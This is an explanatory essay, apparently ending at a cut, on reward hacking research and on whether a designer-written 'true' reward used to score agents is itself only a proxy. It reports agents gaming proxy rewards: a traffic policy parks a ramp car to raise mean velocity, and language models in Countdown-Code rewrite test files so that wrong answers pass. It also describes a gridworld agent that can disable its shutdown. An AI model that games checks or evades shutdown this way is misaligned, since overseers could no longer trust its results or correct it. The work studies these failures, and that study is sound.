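# Whether a designer-written true reward is just another proxy

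## Experiments that score an agent on a reward it was not trained on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns the reward, a number produced by a rule called the reward function. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly might write a reward function that subtracts one point for every step the robot spends inside.

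A written reward rarely captures everything its designer wants. To study the problems this causes, researchers train an agent on one reward and score it on a second, which they call the true reward. But somebody wrote the second reward too, so what the experiment can establish depends partly on how well that reward captures what its designer wants.

A few more terms are needed. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: given a state, it yields an action, or a probability for each available action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The return is the total reward over one run. Chance affects most runs, so designers look at the expected return, the average over all the runs a policy could produce. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy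 with the highest expected sum of rewards. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $R$, that sum is

$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over runs of $\pi$. Optimisation means adjusting the parameters so that $J(\pi, R)$ goes up. The procedure is the same whatever $R$ is, and the designer's reasons for choosing $R$ play no part in it.

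In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a chess program rewarded for taking the opponent's pieces. It might find ways to take pieces even if doing so loses the game. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the score on one reward rises while the score on the reward that the first one stands for falls or fails to rise.

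### The protocol

In chess, anyone can see the hack because the rules determine who won. Most tasks have no such rules, so experimenters build in their own measure of success. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is an early example. It describes small grid worlds, each with a visible reward that the agent receives and a "performance function" that is hidden from it. In one world, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal cell that earns visible reward. Pushing the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, leaves the visible reward unchanged but subtracts ten points from the hidden score.

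An experimental setup of this kind is a testbed. The reward used in training is the proxy reward, P for short, and the reward used for scoring is the written true reward, T. The experiment then runs like this:

1. The experimenter writes down T, and beside it a P that a designer might plausibly have used instead.
2. A training algorithm optimises a policy for P alone. T has no influence on training.
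3. The experimenter runs the finished policy and records both expected returns, $J(\pi, P)$ and $J(\pi, T)$.
4. The experimenter repeats the exercise with more capable agents and plots both returns against capability.

If both curves rise, P was an adequate stand-in for T over that range. If the P curve rises while the T curve falls, the more capable agents have found a way to score well on P that lowers their score on T.

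Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) contributed the fourth step in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They varied capability in four ways: the size of the policy network, how finely the agent can set its actions, how noisy its observations are, and how long it trains. Other groups have since made the same basic comparison with language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the gridworlds as text and trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Training widened the gap between visible and hidden scores, and using larger models did not close it.

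### The car on the ramp

The best-known case from Pan and colleagues is a traffic simulation in which cars join a highway from a ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the learned policy controls the acceleration of the rest. P is the mean velocity of the cars. T is the negative of their mean commute time, so shorter commutes score higher.

Velocity is an understandable choice of proxy for a designer who has only watched people drive. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which reuses this testbed, points out that under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with better traffic and shorter commutes.

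The small policies in the experiment let the car merge, while the larger ones stop it on the ramp. Merging slows the cars on the highway, and there are many more of them, so stopping the car on the ramp raises the mean velocity even though its own velocity is zero. The mean commute time also goes up, because the stopped car never arrives.

Mean velocity and mean commute time can rise together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a 900-metre stretch has twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and that if the ramp car merges, all 21 cars slow to 10 metres per second and take 90 seconds. If the ramp car stops instead, the highway cars stay at 15 metres per second and take 60 seconds each, while the ramp car stands still until the simulation ends, say after 1,500 seconds. Compared with merging, stopping raises mean velocity from 10 to about 14.3 metres per second and mean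 commute time from 90 to about 129 seconds. An optimiser that maximises mean velocity will therefore keep the ramp car stopped, provided the policy can represent that behaviour and training finds it.

Pan and colleagues tested nine such pairs of P and T in four environments: the traffic simulator, an Atari game, and simulators of blood-glucose control and an epidemic. In five of the nine, more capable agents ended up with a lower T. In four, behaviour looked acceptable up to some level of capability and then suddenly became qualitatively different. The paper calls these shifts phase transitions. They are probably the more worrying result, because someone extrapolating from the smaller agents would have had no warning.

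However, the experimenters picked the nine proxies, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice. In the other four pairs, a wrong P did no visible harm to T, so an imperfect proxy can be good enough, at least for agents of the sizes they trained.

### Why an experiment needs a T at all

Without the T curve, the traffic experiment would look like a success, with larger networks producing faster traffic. The P scores don't show when the car stops merging. Someone watching the simulation might notice, if they knew that a parked car is bad, but T turns that judgement into a number for every run.

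*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an evaluation misses without a reward the agent was not trained on. In its testbed, a language model must combine some numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the file containing the test that checks it. P is 1 if the test passes. T is 1 if the model's expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A run with P = 1 and T = 0 counts as a hack, and the hacking rate is the share of such runs.

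Before the reinforcement learning, they trained their models to imitate worked solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Following common practice, they kept only the solutions that passed the test, 15,599 of roughly 16,000. About 1.2% of these were cheats, in which o4-mini had, for instance, rewritten the checking code. The filter could not have caught them because it used P to judge the solutions. After imitation and then reinforcement learning on P, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked 96.3% of its test problems, and P scored every one of those hacks as a correct solution.

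Khalifa and colleagues say that a testbed must allow P and T to diverge, and that T must be easy to compute exactly. Ordinary mathematics problems don't meet the first requirement, because rewarding an answer that passes the check is nearly the same as rewarding a correct one. Large coding environments don't meet the second, because deciding whether a program does its job takes extensive human judgement. Pan and colleagues similarly note that in applications, designers may see the true reward only sporadically or not at all.

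Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting known loopholes in text games and using a program to detect whether a model uses them. This gives a reliable count of planted hacks, but detecting loopholes that nobody planted still requires some other standard.

### The objection

T must be exact and take little compute to evaluate on every run, so it has to be a short rule, and a short rule leaves things out. The objection to the whole method is that T is a specification like P, written by people with the same limited foresight, so it may miss something that matters, or an agent may be able to game it. If T does miss something, an agent can do well on it and still behave badly, and the result will be counted as a success.

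An omission in T distorts the scoring straight away. Gaming T requires optimisation, and nobody optimises for T in the basic protocol, which partly protects the scores. A trick that raises P may still raise T as well, because the two usually resemble each other.

*Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) found that average speed, the standard earlier studies had used to judge driving policies, was a hackable proxy. Its experiments used the simulation software that Pan and colleagues later used. The benchmark that came with the software judged policies by average speed, so average speed had the role of T. When Cui and colleagues trained a policy on it directly, cars on a small merging road averaged 19.34 metres per second, against 7.27 under simulated human driving. But only 1,379 vehicles an hour left the road, against 1,558 with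 human drivers. A policy can get this result by blocking the entrance, because cars that have not yet entered do not count towards the average and the few inside have room to go fast.

Cui and colleagues proposed outflow, the number of vehicles leaving per hour, as a better standard. A policy trained on outflow reached 1,804 vehicles an hour and still averaged 16.21 metres per second, so the change was an improvement. But in *Cooperative Cruising*, Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024) found that outflow depends on how long the simulation runs, because in a long enough run a later surge can make up for an earlier blockage. They went back to average speed and corrected it by counting every car waiting to enter as having a speed of zero.

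Mean commute time, the T of the ramp example, also has flaws, and the invented numbers above can illustrate one. Suppose the simulation ends after 600 seconds instead of 1,500, and the parked car's commute counts only up to that moment. Blocking the ramp now gives a mean commute of about 86 seconds, compared with 90 for merging, so blocking scores better on T. Even over a longer run, small savings for many drivers can outweigh one driver's very long wait when commutes are averaged. Some designers would accept that trade and others would not, and the formula for the mean doesn't determine who is right.

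### Three things and two gaps

Stating the objection exactly requires a third term besides the proxy reward P and the true reward T: the intended goal G, which is what the designer or the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the traffic case, P is mean velocity, T is mean commute time, and G is something like a road that gets people where they are going without undue delay to anyone, while T does not measure whether a delay is undue.

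Leike and colleagues treat the hidden performance function as the ground truth within their gridworlds. They write that outside the gridworlds, the desired behaviour would define such a function only implicitly, and neither the agent nor the designer would have access to it. Other work uses "true" to mean something different. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines the true objective as unobserved and "capturing what developers actually want", which is G.

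The survey's "proxy gap" runs all the way from P to G. A testbed splits that distance in two. If G could be written as a function on the same scale as the others, then for any policy

$$J(\pi, G) - J(\pi, P) = \underbrace{\left[J(\pi, T) - J(\pi, P)\right]}_{\text{measured}} + \underbrace{\left[J(\pi, G) - J(\pi, T)\right]}_{\text{unmeasured}}$$

The subtraction is only schematic, since velocity and commute time have different units and in practice experimenters compare the directions of the curves. But it shows where the objection applies. Experimenters observe the gap from P to T, but the experiment gives no information about the gap from T to G, which could be negligible or larger than the measured one.

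One of the gridworlds shows the second gap on a small scale. The agent has to pass through a corridor where a tile shuts it down half the time, but it can take a detour to press a button that disables the shutdown. The designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so the hidden function counts only runs without an interruption. Leike and colleagues concede that this is an imperfect approximation, which can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be shut down.

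When Çağatan and Zhao tested the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking in this world without training it there, it scored 41.27 on the hidden function, about the maximum. They then read the transcripts and found that the model had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect, walked straight onto it, and, after being shut down, reasoned that it must have picked the item up. If G is only that the agent should leave the button alone, T's score is correct. If G is that the agent would also accept shutdown once it understood what the tile does, the score is not evidence of whether the model meets G.

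## What "true" can mean in these experiments

Researchers call a reward "true" for different reasons, and the reason affects what we can conclude from a falling T curve. Some experimenters declare T to be the truth for the length of the experiment. Others present T as a better approximation to the goal G than P. In theoretical work, "true reward" usually means G itself, which nobody has written down. Some researchers doubt that any reward function matches G exactly.

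### Four uses of the word

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the clearest case of stipulation. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Gao and colleagues took a model that already predicted which of two answers people prefer and defined its output as the ground truth. Within the experiment, an answer is good if that model gives it a high score, so the model can't be wrong about which answers are good. But because the model stands in for human labellers, one can still ask whether the results carry over to people.

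Leike and colleagues claim more for the hidden performance function that serves as the ground truth in their gridworlds. They designed it to capture both the agent's task and the safety of its behaviour. This T approximates G more closely, but it still depends on choices that someone else could make differently. For example, an agent that does nothing is safe in these worlds, yet it can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Each function also fits one environment and may not carry over to other instances of the same problem. Leike and colleagues consider this T good enough for scoring but not for optimising, and they warn that the shutdown corridor's function could introduce a bias if used as a training objective.

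In more theoretical papers, the true reward is G. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes a designer who knows the true reward function only implicitly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep this usage in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where $r^*$ is the function that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. They hold that $r^*$ is too complex to codify exactly, and they model it as a random variable because the agent does not know it. Wang and colleagues also treat the true objective as unobserved, and they explain why written evaluators fall short of it. An evaluator compresses many considerations, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating one, can get the same score.

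Both arguments apply to T as well, because neither depends on whether anyone trains on the evaluator. Marklund and colleagues show that if a designer conveys $r^*$ in a message of $k$ bits, and the reward function $\hat{r}$ depends on $r^*$ only through that message, then

$$k \geq \mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r})$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. A formula for mean commute time takes a few lines of code, so it can't hold more than a few lines' worth of information about what road users want. That may still be enough to tell a moving car from a parked one.

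*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, is more cautious about whether a true reward exists. It defines one kind of reward hacking as scoring high on the training reward but not on the true reward, "to the extent that" a true reward can be well defined. The post also points out that more than one person's intentions may be involved. A model that exploits a flawed training reward goes against the developer's intention, while a deployed model that cheats on a task a user has set in words goes against the user's, possibly even if its training reward was sound.

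### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a vocabulary in 2018 that helps to place P, T and G. Rudner and Toner illustrate it in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, which here are to move the mug within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards the robot for keeping away from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in the real world.

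G is the ideal specification, P is part of the design specification, and the trained policy's behaviour is the revealed specification. The scheme has no separate category for T, which is a second attempt to write down G. The experimenter keeps T out of training and uses it only to score the policy's behaviour. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes misspecification as a mistake that creates a gap between the ideal and design specifications. The same kind of gap can exist between G and T.

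The scheme also helps diagnose failures. If a policy scores well on P and badly on T, P rewards behaviour that T does not. If it scores badly on both, training may have failed to maximise P, and the run is no evidence that P was a bad choice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls a related discrepancy the reward-result gap. An agent with a good reward can still behave badly, for example because it explored too little or because training stalled.

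Rudner and Toner define the ideal specification by the designer's desires. Kenton and colleagues ask whose wants should count, and which wants. The specification could reflect one person, a company or all of humanity. It could be based on people's instructions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if better informed, or the values of their society. On the ramp, an operator who wants high throughput and a driver who wants to get to work have different ideal specifications, so a T that matches one may be a poor proxy for the other.

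### A written reward as evidence about the goal

If "true" means "what the designer wants", we need a way to infer the designer's wishes from the written reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered, and drives through it. Her test maps had no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on them. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

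The inference goes as follows:

1. Describe each run $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells the robot crosses. A reward function gives each feature a weight, so the reward for a run is $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$. Alice's written weights are $\tilde{w}$, and the weights that express what she wants are $w^*$.
2. Assume that designers tend to write rewards that work where they expect to use them. The probability that Alice writes $\tilde{w}$ then rises with the true value of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces in her test environment $\tilde{M}$:

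$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

   Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature count of a robot that follows $\tilde{w}$ in $\tilde{M}$, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is.

3. Turn this round with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each candidate $w$:

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

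   $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees Alice's reward. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the exponential term over all the rewards she might have written.

4. Have the robot plan cautiously, avoiding states to which the remaining candidates give very different values.

Alice's test maps contain no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero, as it would be for any other reward she might have written. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde{Z}(w)$, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about that weight from her reward. It does learn about dirt and grass, because her choice of weights affected what happened there.

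Computing $\tilde{Z}(w)$ exactly is impractical, since every term requires solving a planning problem. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, the robot reasons as if it had watched $\beta$ expert demonstrations of the behaviour Alice's reward produces on the test maps. In their simulations, robots that reasoned this way and planned cautiously did substantially better than robots that took the written reward literally.

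The same reasoning applies to T. Whoever wrote T had certain policies in mind, and T is good evidence about G when it is used to compare those policies. It is weak evidence about G when it is used to score behaviour the writer never considered, as Alice's reward is for lava, and optimisation is good at finding such behaviour. For example, Cui and colleagues recommended outflow with blocked entrances in mind, so it is informative about blocking, but they had probably not pictured the long runs where Veksler and colleagues found that it fails.

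We can therefore check T by listing other goals that fit the situations its author had in mind about as well as T does, and seeing whether they rank the new policy the same way. For ordinary driving, mean and median commute time probably rank policies in much the same way. With the invented numbers used above for the ramp, their rankings differ, because parking the car raises the mean but lowers the median from 90 seconds to 60. So the verdict against parking depends on choosing the mean over the median, and ordinary traffic would have given the designer little reason to think about that choice. The verdict needs a separate justification, such as the fact that one driver never gets to work.

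### Whether a goal can be a reward function

Inverse reward design assumes that there is some $w^*$ to infer. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a reward function can express. They separate the task a designer has in mind from the signal she uses to convey it to a learner. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The signal is a Markov reward, which can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They prove that for each kind of task there are cases that no Markov reward captures.

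A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a controller passes two ramps in turn and at each can either admit or hold the waiting car. The designer wants equal treatment, so admitting both cars is acceptable, holding both is acceptable, and treating them differently is not. Write $a_1$ and $h_1$ for the rewards for admitting and holding at the first ramp, and $a_2$ and $h_2$ for those at the second. Admitting both has to score higher than admitting only the first:

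$$a_1 + a_2 > a_1 + h_2, \quad \text{so} \quad a_2 > h_2$$

Holding both has to score higher than holding only the first:

$$h_1 + h_2 > h_1 + a_2, \quad \text{so} \quad h_2 > a_2$$

No numbers satisfy both conditions.

The contradiction disappears if the state includes a record of what happened at the first ramp, because the reward at the second can then depend on it. Abel and colleagues deliberately left out history-based rewards, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that such rewards may not be a reasonable target for learning. That is a good reason to restrict P but a much weaker one to restrict T, because no agent has to learn from T. An experimenter can directly score the log of a finished run for equal treatment.

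*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks at three more kinds of task: multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and modal. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. The gridworld with the box has a modal goal, since the agent should leave the box where it can still be moved back. Leike and colleagues handled this with fixed penalties for a box next to a wall or in a corner. This worked because they knew the map and could tell in advance which positions were irreversible. They would have to work out the penalties again for another map.

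Leike and colleagues, in their paper on reward modelling, give a general argument that a suitable reward always exists. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should. As long as $H$ is not empty, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$, and any policy that is optimal for this reward then behaves acceptably. They present this only as an existence proof. It does not show that a learned model could represent such a function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

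Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that a similar construction works with Markov rewards, but they note that the argument is about optimal behaviour and doesn't cover how the other policies rank. This is a serious limitation for scoring, because agents in testbeds are rarely optimal and an experimenter needs T to distinguish a policy that strands one driver from a policy that strands fifty.

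The existence proof also assumes that every history either belongs to $H$ or doesn't. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, question assumptions of this kind. They distinguish uncertainty about values, where there is a fact about what people value that the designer has yet to learn, from indeterminacy, where the people concerned have no shared standard, so observing them more closely won't reveal one. They compare this with the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Some philosophers hold that there is an exact number, although nobody knows it, and Dobbe and colleagues see a similar assumption behind attempts to learn a human reward function from behaviour.

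They also use the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they are not equal. A numerical reward cannot represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

In an earlier paper with the same main title, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) discuss a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs and reported false matches. Of the members falsely matched, 40% were people of colour. Amazon's researchers replied that the test had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a high-risk task. The two sides disagreed largely about what standard the system had to meet, which more data about its error rates would not have settled.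 Anyone writing a T for face recognition has to take a side, if only by choosing a threshold.

If Dobbe and colleagues are right, G leaves some pairs of policies unranked, and a T that gives every policy a number ranks those pairs arbitrarily. T can still be faithful to G by Abel and colleagues' standard, under which a reward expresses a partial ranking if it orders the ranked pairs correctly. T's ordering is arbitrary only where G leaves the comparison open, as it may when one policy saves many drivers a little time but makes one driver wait much longer.

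Even if G has no gaps, finding out what it is may be hard. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who tries to recover a person's reward function from behaviour alone. It models the person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Even an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly can't tell which pair produced it. A driver who merges smoothly may want to merge and be good at planning. She may want nothing and have a planner that produces merging whatever the reward. Or she may want to avoid merging and have a planner that always makes her do the opposite of what she wants.

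For any policy $\pi$ and reward function $R$, there is some planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this, because a planner whose output doesn't depend on the reward is among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity.

This result shows that inferring people's goals requires some assumption about how their behaviour departs from what they want. It doesn't show that people have no goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and observe that people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The reward-modelling paper is more optimistic and assumes that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, on the grounds that most humans learn what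 others intend. That may well be true, but a normative assumption is still needed. If an experimenter trains T on people's choices, T still depends on an assumption about human error that didn't come from those choices.

### Whether the objection leads to a regress

These points seem to start a regress. In the experiment, P counts as flawed because it departs from T. But T also departs from G, so someone ought to check T against a better reward, T′. Someone has to write T′ too, so it also needs checking. On this view, an experiment can only show that two proxies disagree, and "true" is just a label for one of them.

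The argument is right that T is a proxy for G, but T can still be a better proxy than P. Outflow, for example, is a flawed measure of good traffic but a better one than uncorrected average speed. To conclude that parking the ramp car is worse than letting it merge, an experimenter only needs T and G to rank those two policies the same way, which is a much weaker requirement than T equaling G. She can check this without writing a T′ by describing the two policies to people who use the road.

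The regress therefore stops wherever people can judge an outcome directly. The reward-modelling paper assumes they often can, because for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The regress remains a problem where unaided people struggle to judge outcomes. The paper's examples include machine code and the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem, which may take a long time to appear.

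Other conclusions need no access to G at all. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions. Take P as the first function and T as the second. With merging as $\pi$ and parking as $\pi'$, the ramp example meets the definition. G does not appear in it, and the definition is symmetric, so it makes no difference which function the experimenter calls true. Mean velocity and mean commute time would remain a hackable pair even if commute time turned out to be a bad measure of traffic.

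The choice of T affects whether the result matters. Mean velocity and the number of red cars on the road might also be a hackable pair, but that would be of no interest. The result about commute times is interesting because a designer could easily want short commutes and write down velocity. Extending this result to G requires a separate argument about how T relates to G. Even if P is unhackable with respect to T, and T with respect to G, P may still be hackable with respect to G, because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, unhackability is not transitive.

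### What each reading allows an experimenter to conclude

In the ramp experiment, P rises and T falls. How much that supports depends on what the experimenter means by "true".

| Meaning of "true" | What the ramp result supports | What a stronger claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| T is the truth by stipulation | Training on mean velocity can lengthen the mean commute | A reason to expect the same with rewards that people care about |
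| T is closer to G than P is | Parking the car is probably worse for road users than merging | Evidence that T and G rank these two policies alike |
| The true reward is G, which nobody has written down | Longer commutes are evidence of a lower true reward | An account of which situations T's author had in mind, or direct judgements from road users |
| No reward function matches G exactly | Parking is worse, if the people affected agree that it is | A decision by those people on the comparisons they have left open |

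When T rises along with P, the experimenter has to be more careful, because T may leave something out. A falling T can also mislead. If someone writes T around familiar ways of doing a task, an unfamiliar good solution may look like a hack. In a 2016 game, the Go program AlphaGo gained the advantage with its 37th move, which no human would have recommended. The reward-modelling paper uses this move as an example of a creative solution that designers need to distinguish from a loophole.

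The meaning of "true" can also change between a paper's theory and its experiments. In the theory of inverse reward design, $w^*$ stands for whatever Alice wants. To score their robots, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to write $w^*$ as a function that favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. Their experiment therefore shows that the method can cope with an omission they deliberately made in the proxy. If they had overlooked some other hazard, $w^*$ would have omitted it too, and a robot that ran into it would have lost no points.

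## What designers put into the true reward: blood glucose and epidemic control

Anyone who writes a true reward has to decide whose interests it counts, which terms it includes and how much weight each term gets. This applies even to the commute-time reward in the ramp example. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives one version, which weights commute time and acceleration at 1 each and headway (the gap to the car in front) at 0.1. Few people would object to these choices, so readers can easily forget that somebody made them. The choice is much easier to see in a diabetes treatment simulator, for which two groups of researchers picked opposite things as the true reward.

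### One simulator, two true rewards

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood, so they have to inject it. Without enough insulin, glucose climbs, which can kill within weeks and, in milder form, damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. If they inject too much, glucose drops too low (hypoglycaemia), and a severe episode can cause confusion, a seizure or unconsciousness. In the simulator, a virtual patient eats meals and wears a glucose monitor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the agent sees the last four hours of readings and doses and decides how much insulin to give.

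In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the proxy reward is a clinical measure of glucose risk, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and any hospital visits. Pan and colleagues chose this true reward to reflect the priorities of a patient who is short of money and might prefer the cheapest plan to the safest one. Their larger policy networks lowered the patient's risk more than the smaller ones did, but they also gave more insulin and made treatment more expensive overall, so they are misaligned by this true reward.

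Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with the roles reversed. Their true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and their proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin.

| | Pan and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward P | Low glucose risk | Low cost |
| Written true reward T | Low expected cost to the patient | Low health risk |
| Policy that counts as misaligned | One that makes the patient safer but costs more | One that saves money but endangers the patient |

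The two pairs are probably not exact mirror images, though neither paper gives formulas for its glucose rewards. Pan and colleagues take their risk measure from a 2000 paper by Boris Kovatchev and colleagues. Liu and colleagues, who follow Laidlaw's setup, list its T as "magni_bg", the name of a different risk function. The cost terms look more alike. Laidlaw and colleagues mention only the cost of insulin, but Liu and colleagues call P "expected patient cost", and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) says that it also covers hospital visits, which matches Pan and colleagues' description of T.

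*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* is not entirely consistent about the objective of the glucose task. Its text makes cost the true reward, while its summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk. Pan and colleagues also classify the pair as "ontological", meaning that P and T use different quantities to capture the same concept. This fits the ramp example, where speed and commute time are both attempts to measure congestion. It fits the glucose example less well, since a patient's bill and a patient's health are separate things someone might want. The experiment seems to be more about a conflict between two interests than about a bad measurement of one.

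### What the emergency visit is worth

To compare the two treatments, Pan and colleagues use two average prices: \$1,350 for an emergency visit after a hypoglycaemic episode and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin. Suppose one treatment uses $\Delta U$ more units than another and prevents $\Delta V$ visits. The difference in cost is then

$$\Delta C = 0.32\,\Delta U - 1350\,\Delta V$$

The treatment that uses more insulin is the more expensive one whenever $\Delta C$ is positive, which means

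$$\frac{\Delta U}{\Delta V} > \frac{1350}{0.32} \approx 4{,}219$$

So the safer treatment costs more overall once it uses more than about 4,219 extra units of insulin for each visit it prevents. Many adults with type 1 diabetes use about 40 or 50 units a day, so this is roughly three months' supply. The larger networks' treatment cost more, so it must have exceeded this threshold.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list 5,760 steps for a run of the glucose task, or 20 days at five minutes a step. A controller that gave ten extra units of insulin a day would add 200 units, or \$64, to the bill. It would pay for itself only if it prevented at least one emergency visit in every 21 runs.

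This T puts no value on the episode itself, only on the bill for it. Let $s$ be the value in dollars that the patient places on avoiding the fear, pain and danger of one severe episode. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{1350 + s}{0.32}$$

and every dollar of $s$ raises it by about three units of insulin. Take an invented treatment that uses 6,000 extra units per visit prevented. The insulin costs \$1,920, which is \$570 more than the visit. If $s$ is zero, the treatment is misaligned. If $s$ is above \$570, it is the better of the two, and nothing about the controller or the patient's glucose has changed.

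Many people would probably pay \$570 to avoid a seizure if they had the money. Pan and colleagues' patient is short of money, so what this patient would pay may be a poor measure of how bad the episode is. A designer who sets $s$ by asking patients what they would pay will get a lower number from poorer patients, even if they suffer just as much.

The threshold also depends on who pays, because the same treatment has a different "expected cost" for each payer. If an insurer covers the insulin and the patient pays for the emergency visit, no amount of insulin is too expensive for the patient. If the patient pays for the insulin and only \$150 of the visit, the threshold falls to about 469 units. For a public health service that pays for both, the threshold would again be 4,219 units, or a different number if its prices differ.

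It is still reasonable to include cost. Pan and colleagues cite research on patients who use less insulin than they need because of its cost. A controller that prescribes more insulin than a patient can afford may leave that patient worse off than one that prescribes a cheaper treatment, because the patient skips doses. Money is part of G for such a patient, though it is hard to believe it is all of G.

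### The cheapest treatment

The \$1,350 figure is the price of a visit for low glucose. If T's hospital term counts only such visits, withholding insulin gets the best possible score. The patient then has no insulin bill and almost no risk of low glucose, so the expected cost is close to zero, but type 1 diabetes is fatal without insulin. Including emergencies caused by high glucose in the hospital term would reduce this problem, but their price would have to be high enough to outweigh the savings from withholding insulin.

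Pan and colleagues trained on risk and used cost only for scoring, so no agent had a reason to look for this loophole. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent on a cost reward, and it did find something of the kind. Scored on health risk, where numbers closer to zero are better, their results were:

| Policy | Health-risk score |
|---|---|
| Trained on health risk, their T | −43,400 |
| Base policy, which imitates a conventional insulin controller | −72,600 |
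| Trained on cost, their P | −599,000 |

If the score is the plain sum of the Magni risk over 5,760 steps, the agent trained on cost averaged a risk of about 104 per step. A patient would average about the same risk if their glucose stayed near 590 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), compared with the usual target range's upper limit of 180 mg/dL.

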